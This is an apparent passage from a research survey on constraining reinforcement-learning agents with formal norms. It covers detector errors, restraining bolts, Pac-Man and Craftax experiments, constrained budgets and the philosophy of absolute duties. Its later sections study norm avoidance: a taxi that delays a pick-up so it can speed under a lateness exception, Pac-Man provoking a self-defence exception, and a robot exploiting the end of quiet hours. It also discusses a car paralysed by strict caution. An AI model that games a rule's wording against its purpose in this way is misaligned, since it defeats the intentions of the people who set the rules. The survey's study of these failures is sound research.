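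*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such objectives can be translated into long-run average rewards, provided a reward machine supplies some memory. In its example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that visits once and then drives on has the same long-run average as a car that never visits. A reward machine that tracks the number of visits can instead give the car 1 per step after exactly one visit and nothing otherwise.

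The paper also proves that an agent can learn the best policy in the limit. Learning may take arbitrarily long, and the agent can't know when it is close, because average rewards aren't PAC-learnable either. To see why, suppose the agent in the two-room example earns 1 per step until its first accident and nothing afterward. The safe room then averages 1 in the long run and the other room averages 0, but an agent that has not yet seen an accident can't tell them apart.

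Average rewards also work poorly for some norms. If the agent loses a fixed amount for each violation, a finite number of violations does not change the long-run average. To enforce a ban, the machine has to record the first violation and give no reward from then on, so the agent has no reason to avoid a second violation or to fulfil a contrary-to-duty obligation. The normative bolt's resets solve that problem, but for a discounted sum of rewards, not an average.

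Work since 2025 has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for objectives about recurring events, assuming a simulator that can sample any state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) concerns guarantees that hold in the limit for reaching a goal. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) extends the negative result to certificates, which are mathematical evidence that an agent will reach its target with probability 1. An algorithm can neither learn a correct certificate nor check a supplied one from samples alone, again because of rare transitions. Finitely many samples are enough if p_min is known.

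### Errors in the labels

All these guarantees assume the labels are correct. If a detector misses one violation in 100 and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 violations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent. If a shield relies on this detector, a missed violation would leave its formula satisfied according to the recorded labels, even though the agent had broken the norm.

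Missed violations also weaken the penalties during training. If the detector misses a share m of violations, the average penalty per violation falls from w to w(1 − m). On the grid, where the penalty is 5.2, a miss rate of 2 percent lowers the average to 5.10. This is below the threshold of 5.14, so the agent learns to enter the forbidden corner. A penalty of 10 would still work if the detector missed nearly half of the violations.

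This calculation assumes that misses are random. A camera that fails only in fog may have a low error rate overall, but the agent can learn that running a red light in fog has no penalty. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent never receives it in fog.

A detection error can also persist in the automaton's state. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the customer but its detector doesn't register this. The automaton stays in "customer next", so at the junction the robot turns back to the customer, which breaks the norm. This second visit counts as the first, so the automaton records no violation.

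False alarms cause the opposite problem by punishing permitted actions. In their 2026 paper on deep learning, Neufeld and colleagues describe both kinds of error as an open problem that can slow learning and worsen the final policy. They assume a correct labelling function throughout, and the bolt's automata received exact labels even when the agent learned from images of the game.

### Neural networks

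The theorems for ordered bolts assume a table with a value for every state and action. Such a table becomes impractical in large environments, and so does computing the penalties, which took about two and a half hours for the merchant's two norms. A neural network can replace the table, but updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. The proof that Q-learning converges then no longer applies, and the agent may never reach the optimal policy that the theorems describe.

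Neufeld and colleagues therefore replace the proof with measurement. For each set of norms in Pac-Man, a search program tried 100 choices of penalties between 50 and 5,000. For each choice, it trained five policies and observed each of them for 1,000 games. It then scored the penalties by

average normalised reward + Σᵢ b^rank(i) × (average compliance with norm i)

where compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and falls towards 0 as violations increase. More important norms have a higher rank. A large enough b would reproduce a strict ranking, but they deliberately chose a moderate value of 10, since under a strict ranking a self-driving car might never leave the garage. So they gave up the strict ranking as a goal as well as the proof.

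After the search, they trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and tested each for 10,000 games. This avoids reporting a result that looked good during the search only by luck.

A test has the advantage over the theorems of evaluating a policy that actually exists. If a policy completes 10,000 independent games without a violation, one can be 95 percent confident that it breaks the norm in fewer than about 3 games in 10,000. This bound applies only to games like those in the test, and only to the policy tested, since another training run with the same penalties can produce a policy that behaves differently.

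A shield's proof still holds when the agent uses a neural network, as long as the shield's model and labels are correct. The table compares the methods, all of which depend on correct labels.

| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | No run breaks the formula, even during training | All possible transitions, without probabilities | An event missing from the model |
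| Normative supervisor | The agent takes no action that the prover finds forbidden, if another is available | None | Dead ends |
| Restraining bolt with chosen penalties | The best policy for the enlarged problem is also best for the original | None | Penalties that are too small; unfinished learning |
| Ordered bolt | Every optimal policy follows the ranking, measured by discounted violations | Transition probabilities and rewards | Errors in the model; unfinished learning |
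| Makarova and Abbas's policy improvement | A local optimum of reward that keeps the required probability of compliance | Transition probabilities | Risks that add up across states |
| Perez and colleagues' PAC algorithm | A nearly best probability of satisfying the formula after finitely many samples | Recurrence time or smallest transition probability | A wrong value for either; no limit on violations while learning |
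| Average reward with a reward machine | The best policy in the limit | None | Stopping after any finite time |
| Bolt with neural networks | None; tests measure compliance | None | Situations unlike those in the tests |

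## What compliance costs

A proof of compliance doesn't tell a designer how much of the task the agent will still get done. The price of compliance is the best reward achievable without the norms minus the best achievable with them:

price = V(best policy) − V(best policy that keeps the norms)

On the three-by-three grid, complying with the norms lowers the best achievable reward from 9 to 4.37, a loss of 4.63. Compliance can't raise the best achievable reward, because every policy open to the compliant agent is also open to the unconstrained one.

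Experiments compare trained agents, which may fall short of the best policy. If the agent without norms falls short by e and the agent with norms by e′, the experimenter observes

measured loss = price + e′ − e

A norm can lower an agent's score far more when it is imposed after training than when the agent trains under it. On the small Pac-Man board, for example, the normative supervisor ruined the score of an agent that had trained without the norm, but not that of an agent trained under it. The first agent lost points because its policy didn't suit the norm, rather than because of the norm itself.

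Computing time and memory are a separate cost, which doesn't show up in the reward at all.

### Six sets of norms for Pac-Man

The most detailed measurements come from the 2026 paper in which Neufeld and colleagues extended the normative restraining bolt to deep learning. Their Pac-Man maze has 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two large pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet, 200 per ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 500 if a ghost catches him and 1 for every step. He can score at most 1,795 if he eats both ghosts after each large pellet, and at most 995 if he eats none.

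The six sets combine four norms:

- Vegan: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- Blue permission: he may eat the blue ghost. Together with the vegan norm, this makes him "vegetarian". (In the earlier tests, the vegetarian ate the orange ghost instead.)
- Hungry: he must eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, he must stop for one move.

Two algorithms learned to play under these norms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a Q-table. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how much each update can change them. Both received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, along with the state of each norm's automaton. Training took between 2.5 million and 20 million steps.

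The penalties came from the search described earlier, which tried 100 choices per set. For the vegan norm, both the violations and the score fell as the penalty rose, then levelled off. The penalty selected was 1,637. A ghost is worth only 200 points, so much of this penalty is presumably a margin for imperfect learning.

| Norms | Algorithm | Games in which he failed to eat in time | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
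|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
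| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan, pause | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, pause | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The first two rows count every ghost, since the vegan norm would forbid them all. Both algorithms almost always kept the pause norm.

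Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on greyscale images of the game. It did about as well under the vegan norm, with 0.0009 ghosts eaten per game and a score of 837, but training failed for every set of norms that combined the hungry norm with another. They attribute this to the delay between the decision not to eat a ghost and the penalty, which arrives only when the score reaches 100.

### Points for ghosts

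Under the vegan norm, DQN's score fell by 621 points, or 42 percent. Without norms, it ate 3.71 ghosts per game, worth about 742 points, so the lost ghost points more than account for the drop. Excluding ghost points, the score rose from about 748 to 867. Most of this gain came from winning more often, since a win is worth 1,000 points more than being caught.

The norm still lowers the agent's expected score, because eating ghosts earns points. An agent that maximises its score should accept some danger to eat them. Being caught loses at least 1,000 points, so chasing a ghost for 200 points can be worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being caught by less than 20 percentage points. An agent without norms probably takes many such risks and so wins fewer games.

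Whether the loss of 621 points matters depends on why the designer put those points in the reward. In the trinket shop, when one thief in ten is caught, the ban on theft lowers the return by 20, all of it profit from stealing. Nobody would count that as a reason against the ban. The vegan norm is similar if the real aim is to clear the maze. A loss of pellets or wins would be more worrying, but neither occurred here.

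In the vegetarian results, PPO ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, although it was free to eat them, while DQN ate 1.90. PPO scored 251 points less as a result. DQN earned its higher score under the same norms, so the difference comes from PPO's poorer learning. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the two ghosts apart.

### When the norms conflict

An agent that clears the maze can't keep both the hungry and vegan norms. Neufeld and colleagues gave the hungry norm priority, so the best plan is to eat one ghost early and no more. The PPO agent came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game, winning 82 percent of its games and scoring 909.

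DQN won 18 percent of its games and scored 44. It ate a ghost in fewer than 10 percent of games but missed the deadline in only 41 percent. In about half of its games, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived.

PPO's result shows that the same norms allow a score of at least 909, so nearly all of DQN's loss came from training. The comparison somewhat favors PPO, because the search for penalties used PPO.

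Adding a norm can't raise the best achievable reward, yet PPO scored 121 points more when it also had to pause after eating a ghost. Only about 13 of those points came from eating slightly more ghosts, so PPO must also have been roughly 100 points short of what was possible under the hungry and vegan norms alone.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* gives a cleaner measurement in a different game, Craftax, where the agent gathers resources and needs food to survive. One norm forbade killing harmless creatures such as cows, though the agent could grow plants for food instead. Without the norm, the agent killed at least one harmless creature in 95 percent of episodes and scored 37.1. Four training methods brought the killing close to zero, and their strictest versions all scored between 30.9 and 31.9, a loss of about 16 percent. Because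 such different methods lost about the same amount, the loss probably comes mostly from the norm itself rather than from the training method.

### The car that stays in the garage

In these games, the agents achieved almost full compliance with a moderate loss of performance. Under a strict ranking, compliance can keep an agent from doing its task at all. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip carries some risk of a collision, the car never leaves the garage.

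Suppose the owner has three options, with these illustrative figures:

| Plan | Expected collisions per million days | Value to the owner per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | $0 |
| Drive slowly on quiet roads | 0.5 | $6 |
| Drive normally | 1 | $10 |

A car whose first priority is to minimise collisions stays in the garage, even if a day's driving would be worth $10 million. It also ignores every lower-ranked norm, so it stays there even if the second norm requires it to take an injured person to hospital.

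This happens because a lower objective in a strict ranking only breaks ties. Ties are common in a deterministic environment because many plans violate no norms. When outcomes are uncertain, two plans rarely have exactly the same expected number of violations, so the top norm determines almost every choice. The merchant that circled near its home was stuck for a simpler reason, because its only road to the market was certain to break a norm.

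Computing the penalties from the ranking doesn't help, because the ranking itself is the wrong objective. A penalty of less than $8 million per collision makes the car drive normally, and one between $8 million and $12 million makes it drive slowly. Reproducing the ranking takes a penalty of more than $12 million, which makes the car stay at home.

### Absolute duties under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute duties, which hold whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what such a duty implies when an act has a probability p of violating it. He considers three answers, each resembling a way of constraining a learning agent.

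| When the ban applies | Difficulty | Similar method |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever p is above 0 | Almost any act might break some forgotten promise, so the ban covers nearly everything | Ranking expected violations first |
| Only when p is 1 | Almost nothing is certain, so the ban hardly ever applies | A filter that removes only actions it can prove forbidden |
| Whenever p is above a threshold t | Two permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one | A probabilistic shield |

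*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives the best-known example of the problem with the threshold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account (*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*), two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people. A sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The sniper's moral theory permits killing a murderer but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the avalanche unknowingly.

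Suppose each skier is innocent with probability 0.06, independently of the other, and the threshold is 0.1. The sniper may shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.116. If the theory judges each shot separately, it allows the sniper to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

When a machine applies a risk threshold to each decision separately, the total risk can still grow large. If a shield allows a 0.5 percent risk of violation at each of 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Applying the threshold to the agent's whole history also has odd results. Huemer points out that a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might then need 99 percent certainty to convict in the next trial, while a new juror would need 95 percent.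 Similarly, a delivery robot with a limit on its lifetime risk would have to be more careful on the same streets in its tenth year than in its first.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) proposes applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces too great a risk of wrongful death. Huemer replies that a threshold of 10 percent would then forbid a soldier to shoot one person who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant. But it would allow the soldier to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 percent.

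Huemer's own solution gives up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. The skier problem then disappears, because shooting both skiers adds up the benefits as well as the risks. With this weighted sum, which a restraining bolt also uses, a large enough benefit can justify any violation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to keep some of the absolutism. If the benefits of breaking a norm can never exceed 100 in total and the penalty for a violation is 1,000, no benefit justifies a violation that is sure to happen, but a large one can justify a risk of up to 10 percent. Discounted rewards already have such a limit. If the car earns at most $10 a day and the daily discount is 0.99, its total can't exceed $1,000. With a penalty of $100,000, no amount of driving would justify an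 action sure to cause a collision, but the car would still drive normally. The designer must choose how far the penalty exceeds the limit, which determines the acceptable risk.

Others defend strict priority by ignoring very small risks. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) develops this idea from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk*. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although the drive could kill someone. If a designer told the car to ignore risks below one in 100,000, it could leave the garage. But the designer could divide almost any risk into parts small enough to ignore, for example by counting each minute of the journey separately. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. That would require a model of what is normal, which an MDP doesn't contain.

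### Weakening the ranking

Neufeld and colleagues rank the norms but let a large gain on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. Their scoring formula weights each norm by a base b raised to the power of the norm's rank, so b determines how large the gain must be. With b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten points of compliance with the norm below it.

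One test varied b with the hungry norm ranked above the vegetarian norm. Raising b, which brings the score closer to a strict ranking, improved compliance with the hungry norm only marginally and made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse. Pac-Man's game score also rose as he complied less with the vegetarian norm. A moderate b therefore gave better behaviour overall. The test reused the penalties that the search had tried with b = 10, so a new search at another value might have found better ones.

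The method no longer guarantees that the agent breaks the top norm as rarely as possible, and b is an exchange rate that the norms don't determine. Adding unimportant norms at the bottom of the list can also make a car more cautious about collisions. Suppose driving normally earns the full normalised reward of 1, staying in the garage earns 0, and the daily risk of a collision is one in a million. With b = 10, the car drives if the collision norm has rank 1, because the risk lowers its score by only 0.00001. If six other norms rank below it and driving doesn't affect them, the risk lowers the score by 10 and the car stays in the garage.

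In practice, the search would usually miss so small a risk. With five policies and 5,000 games for each choice of penalties, it would about 95 percent of the time fail to detect a violation with a probability of one in 100,000, and would then rate the policy as perfectly compliant.

Even for common violations, five policies may be too few. In the final tests, a second set of penalties cut DQN's missed deadlines under the hungry and vegetarian norms from 17 to 8 percent, and the orange ghosts it ate from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. The score fell by only 41 points. With b = 10, these penalties should have ranked well above the chosen ones.

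### Setting a budget for violations

A constrained MDP takes a different approach and limits the number of violations directly. In the standard definition, which *SHAPO* (2026) gives, each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the designer chooses a budget β above zero:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β

If c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, β is the permitted discounted number of violations. The usual way to solve the problem is to subtract λ times the violations from the reward and adjust λ, called the multiplier, during training:

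λ ← max(0, λ + η (observed violations − β))

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that replacing the budget limit with the right penalty multiplier doesn't change the best achievable value.

The multiplier also measures what strictness costs. *CLAUSE* (2025), which puts budgets on the steps and tokens that a question-answering agent uses, states the standard result that the best multiplier equals the extra reward per unit of extra budget. For the car, with the budget applied to each day separately, the figures are:

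| Permitted collisions per million days | Best policy | Value per day | Multiplier per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Drive slowly on half of the days, otherwise stay home | $3 | $12 million |
| 0.75 | Drive slowly on half of the days, normally on the rest | $8 | $8 million |
| 1.5 | Drive normally | $10 | $0 |

Permitting another 0.1 collisions per million days is worth 80 cents a day at a budget of 0.75 and $1.20 a day at a budget of 0.25. The designer can therefore see what each further reduction in permitted collisions costs and decide where to stop.

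The Craftax results allow a rough estimate of the same curve.

| Agent | Killings per 1,000 steps | Score | Points lost per killing avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 7.3 | 37.1 | – |
| Small fixed penalty | 3.0 | 35.3 | 0.4 |
| Budget of 0.5 killings per episode | 1.6 | 34.3 | 0.7 |
| Large fixed penalty | 0.02 | 31.8 | 1.6 |

The last column divides the loss in score by the drop in killings per 1,000 steps. This ratio was about four times as high for the last killings avoided as for the first. With only three training runs per method, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible because an agent first gives up the killings it gains least from.

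With a budget, the penalty also adapts to the environment. If wood became more valuable in the merchant game, the multiplier would rise until the merchant kept within the budget again, whereas a fixed penalty might become too small to have that effect.

The designer gives up the idea that every violation should be avoided. An agent with a budget may break a norm whenever doing so increases its reward, as long as violations stay low enough on average. With a budget of zero, the car again stays in the garage, so someone has to choose a higher number, which is as hard to justify as the philosophers' threshold. The budget also doesn't apply during training. In the 2019 paper's algorithm, the multiplier starts at zero, so the agent begins with no reason to comply.

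The best policy may even be random. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a problem with one constraint has an optimal strategy that mixes two deterministic ones at random. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K constraints on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than K states. The car, for example, could decide at random each morning whether to drive carefully, but that would be hard to explain to someone it hit on a day when it had decided not to.

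Because the budget limits an average, good episodes can also make up for bad ones. In Craftax, one alternative judged each episode separately, using the utility

u = g(v) R − v

where R is the episode's reward, v its number of violations, and g(v) is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. The agent had to observe its running totals to know how much of the budget was left. With a budget of one killing per episode, it exceeded the limit in 0.4 percent of episodes. The agent with an average budget of 0.5 killed more than one creature in 1.3 percent of episodes, at almost the same score. The improvement was small but cost nothing measurable. An agent with a small fixed penalty, which scored slightly more, killed more than one creature in 13.8 percent.

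### The cost of computing

Each norm needs an automaton, and the number of states multiplies. If the environment has |S| states and the automaton for norm i has nᵢ, the enlarged problem has up to

|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N

states. With ten three-state automata, the nine-cell grid would have 531,441, though the agent may be unable to reach many of them. Translating a formula into an automaton can also be very expensive in the worst case, but *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* notes that most norms have short formulas and small automata.

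Computing the penalties for an ordered bolt is harder, because the convex hull can contain up to |A|^|S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Even the grid with a single automaton, with 27 states and four actions, gives a limit of 4²⁷, or about 18 million billion. For the merchant's two norms, the computation took 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The program does this only once, before training, but the time and memory required make the method impractical for a game like Pac-Man.

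A neural network receives each automaton's state as a few extra inputs, so ten three-state automata add 30 inputs, whereas they would multiply the size of a table by 59,049. Searching for penalties is still slow. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single core, and a search trains 500 policies, so one set of norms takes about 2,500 hours of processor time, which can be split across many processors. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger sets of norms to need only modestly more trials, but they haven't tested this.

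A constrained MDP can take much less computation, since training adjusts the multiplier within a single run. The designer needs further runs only to compare budgets. In Craftax, each run took about three hours on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. The researchers tried four budgets with three runs each, which took about 36 hours of processor time per norm.

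## Obeying the wording but not the purpose of a norm

The price of compliance is also the most that an agent can win back by finding a way around a norm. On the three-by-three grid, that would be 4.63 points. Let P be the set of policies that the written norms permit, and I the set that their author meant to permit. The agent looks for

max V(π) over all π in P

If some policy in P but outside I earns more reward than every policy in I, a well-trained agent will end up with such a policy, even if only one in a million permitted policies is like this. An agent that picked a permitted policy at random would almost never pick one of these. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) observe in *Normative Narrator* that reinforcement learning agents tend towards opportunistic behaviour because they put high rewards before everything else.

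The shopping robot's rule against theft has such a gap because it forbids only leaving the shop while holding unpaid goods. If the shop also sold food and the robot's owner programmed it to get energy from sandwiches, the robot could eat one in the aisle and leave empty-handed without breaking the rule.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, came across behaviour of this kind while testing a new supervisor. Neufeld's supervisor uses a theorem prover to work out which norms apply. Alcaraz's compares the arguments of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a small program that lists the stakeholder's arguments, the facts that trigger them and the arguments they attack. The norm itself is one of the arguments. For the ban on stopping on the road, F(stop | on road),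 the avatars contain:

| Argument | Stakeholder | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a taxi | Taxi company | The ban |
| The taxi is not in service | Taxi company | "The vehicle is a taxi" |
| There is a parking space nearby | Police | "The vehicle is a taxi" |
| This is a high-speed road | Police | "The vehicle is a taxi" |

In each state, the program keeps only the arguments whose facts are true. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues until nothing changes. Suppose a taxi in service stops on a city street beside a half-empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi's exemption from the ban. The ban therefore applies, and the taxi has violated it. Without the car park, the program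 would accept the exemption and the ban would not apply.

If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the norm's status is still unsettled, the program treats the norm as not in force.

The supervisor judges the state an action leads to. As in Neufeld's training method, punishments for violations go into a separate Q-table, which the agent prioritizes over the reward. After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the company's reasoning private, and reconnect them later to investigate an accident.

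Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Delivering a passenger earned 100 points, and each step subtracted 1 point, or half a point at high speed. The best possible score without a violation was 79, and the taxi reached 77. It lost the other two points because its state description didn't show when the morning was about to end.

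In a second version, the taxi lost no points for time until it had a passenger, and picking one up earned up to 50 points. The taxi now put off the pick-up until evening and then drove fast, which gave it the best possible score of 140.5 without a single violation. The ban on speeding had an exception for late taxis, and the taxi company's avatar counted a taxi as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. If the taxi made every move with the passenger at high speed, the delay gained it 4.5 points, or about 3 percent.

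### Bringing about an exception

Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent formally complies with a norm but gets around its purpose, for instance by triggering an exception. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, a vegan Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if it is next to him. Since eating ghosts earns points, he gains by walking up to one and eating it. Alcaraz also gives a human example, attributing part of the rise in dog adoptions during the Covid-19 lockdowns to people who wanted a reason to go outside.

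The definition separates two things that the earlier methods treat as one. An agent fails to comply with a norm whenever it does what the norm forbids. It violates the norm only if no exception applies at the time. Norm avoidance is non-compliance under an exception, unless the agent has an excuse. There are two:

- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
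- The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have avoided it.

Read literally, Alcaraz's definition requires both excuses at once, but either one is enough in the test cases. The waiting taxi has neither excuse, because only its own choice made it late.

### Three remedies

Each of Alcaraz's remedies gives the agent more Q-tables. In one of them, Q_D(s, a, n) is 0 if norm n is expected to stay in force after action a, and −1 if an exception is expected to arise. The agent is responsible for the exception if another action x would have made it less likely:

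Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The agent records the exceptions it is responsible for and uses another table to estimate whether it will later use them. The remedies differ in what they rank above the reward.

| Remedy | Order of priorities |
|---|---|
| Lex | Avoid violations; avoid using exceptions the agent is responsible for; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | Avoid violations; avoid using such exceptions; reach as many goals as possible; avoid all other non-compliance; maximise reward |
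| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but the agent may use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another goal by compliant means |

Alcaraz tested them on six small deterministic environments. The column "Reward only" is for an agent that ignores the norms.

| Situation | Right behaviour, according to Alcaraz | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks the road, which lifts the ban on driving on the pavement. A car has no other route. | Use the pavement | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
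| 2. The same, but a longer road is open. | Take the longer road | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It can draw too little on purpose, then buy and store cheap energy. | Draw the optimal amount and buy nothing | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4. The same system draws less because it shares energy with neighbours, which is a second goal. | Share, then buy | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
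| 5. A tram may speed only when it is late. It can wait at a stop for extra passengers, then speed. | Leave on time | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. The same, but the stop is busy, and serving more passengers there is a second goal. | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Lex fails in the second case because the obstacle lifted the ban, so the car isn't responsible for the exception. Only the reward then affects the car's choice of route, and the pavement is quicker. Lex-C corrects this by giving the norm some weight even when an exception applies.

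The fourth case is the innocent behaviour that both Lex and Lex-C block. The system still shares its energy, but it can't buy any afterwards, because sharing created the exception. Alcaraz acknowledges that some people may think it shouldn't buy. On that view, Lex-C gets all six cases right.

Lex-O permits the purchase only because the designer has labelled sharing as a goal. It doesn't represent why the agent pursues that goal. In the dog owners' case, Lex would let people adopt a dog in lockdown but not walk it. If owning a dog were a goal, Lex-O would allow the walks, even for someone who adopted the dog just to get out of the house. Alcaraz replies that artificial agents can't be insincere and have no right to a dog, so designers can hold them to a stricter standard than people. That makes wrongly blocked actions easier to accept, although in the energy case they may harm a household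 that did nothing wrong.

Lex-C and Lex-O can also make a permission meaningless. Both put avoiding any non-compliance ahead of the reward, even if the designer has expressly allowed that non-compliance. If Pac-Man's only goal were to clear the maze, permission to eat the blue ghost would be useless to him unless he had to eat it to get through.

The six cases are a weak test of the remedies, since Alcaraz built each one to isolate a combination of conditions that the remedies were designed to handle. Alcaraz didn't try the remedies on the taxi that revealed the problem. The remedies also miss collusion, in which two agents trigger exceptions for each other, so that neither is responsible for its own exception.

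### The spirit of a norm

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a norm without triggering any exception. Arnold and Scheutz, who had co-written the 2017 proposal to constrain agents with explicit norms, argued in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023) that earlier work on machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had overlooked this problem. According to Alcaraz, the paper's scenarios show agents that inconvenience or harm people by following a norm in the way that best serves the agents' own goals.

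For example, a hospital robot might be required to be quiet between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It earns a reward for each clean corridor, so it starts polishing the floor outside a ward at 6:01 a.m. The norm no longer applies by then, and the robot did nothing to make it lapse. Alcaraz's remedies would therefore not correct this behaviour, even though it wakes the patients.

Arnold and Scheutz propose combining common-sense inference with learning from data. The hospital robot would have to infer that the rule exists to let patients sleep, and learn from experience that polishing wakes them. If a designer instead extended the quiet hours to seven, the robot could start polishing at seven and still wake patients.

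### When the wording forbids too much

A norm's wording can also forbid actions that its purpose would allow. A self-driving car that must not cross a solid line may need to cross it to get around an obstacle. One that must keep off the pavement may need to drive onto it to let a fire engine pass. Designers can write such exceptions into the formulas, but only for the cases they think of.

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) describes a tension between respecting norms and departing from them when blind obedience would make things worse. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues go further and argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey on purpose. They distinguish direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. Whoever monitors the agent should waive the penalty for a justified exception. The monitor should still penalize civil disobedience,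 but also log it as a sign that the norm may need reform.

An agent that may disobey norms needs a way to decide when to do so, usually based on the values the norms serve. Neufeld and van Berkel compare this to a judge who appeals to the spirit of the law when the rules don't settle a case. Their "normative narrator" first keeps the actions that break the fewest norms. If several remain and all break at least one, it compares the values behind the broken norms. In their example, a passenger asks a taxi to head east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi drives west towards a shelter, because safety ranks above its duty to the passenger.

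In 100 test episodes, the narrator cut the average number of times the taxi failed to head for safety when it should have from 6.97 to zero. The share of passengers the taxi delivered fell from 98 to 55 percent, partly because it waited so long in safe places that it ran out of time.

The narrator uses values only when every remaining action breaks a norm. This doesn't help the car behind the obstacle, which can comply by waiting there forever. Tulcan addresses such cases with a "value-based" version of the ordered restraining bolt. It treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation whenever those values justify it, even if the norms contain no exception. If the ban on crossing the line exists for safety and the other lane is empty, the car could cross.

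The obvious objection is that this returns to the learner the discretion that the norms were meant to remove. A value needs a measure, just as a norm needs a label, and the agent will look for weaknesses in that too. If the measure of safety is the number of collisions, for example, driving at twice the speed limit on an empty road at night looks perfectly safe. Errors also matter more when an agent can choose among many possible violations. Suppose none of 200 violations is really justified, but the agent's estimates wrongly approve each one with a probability of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks justified is

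1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An agent that maximises reward among the approved actions will then commit that violation if it yields the most reward. Neufeld and van Berkel's narrower rule limits this danger because a value can never overrule a fully compliant action, but for the same reason it leaves the car stuck.

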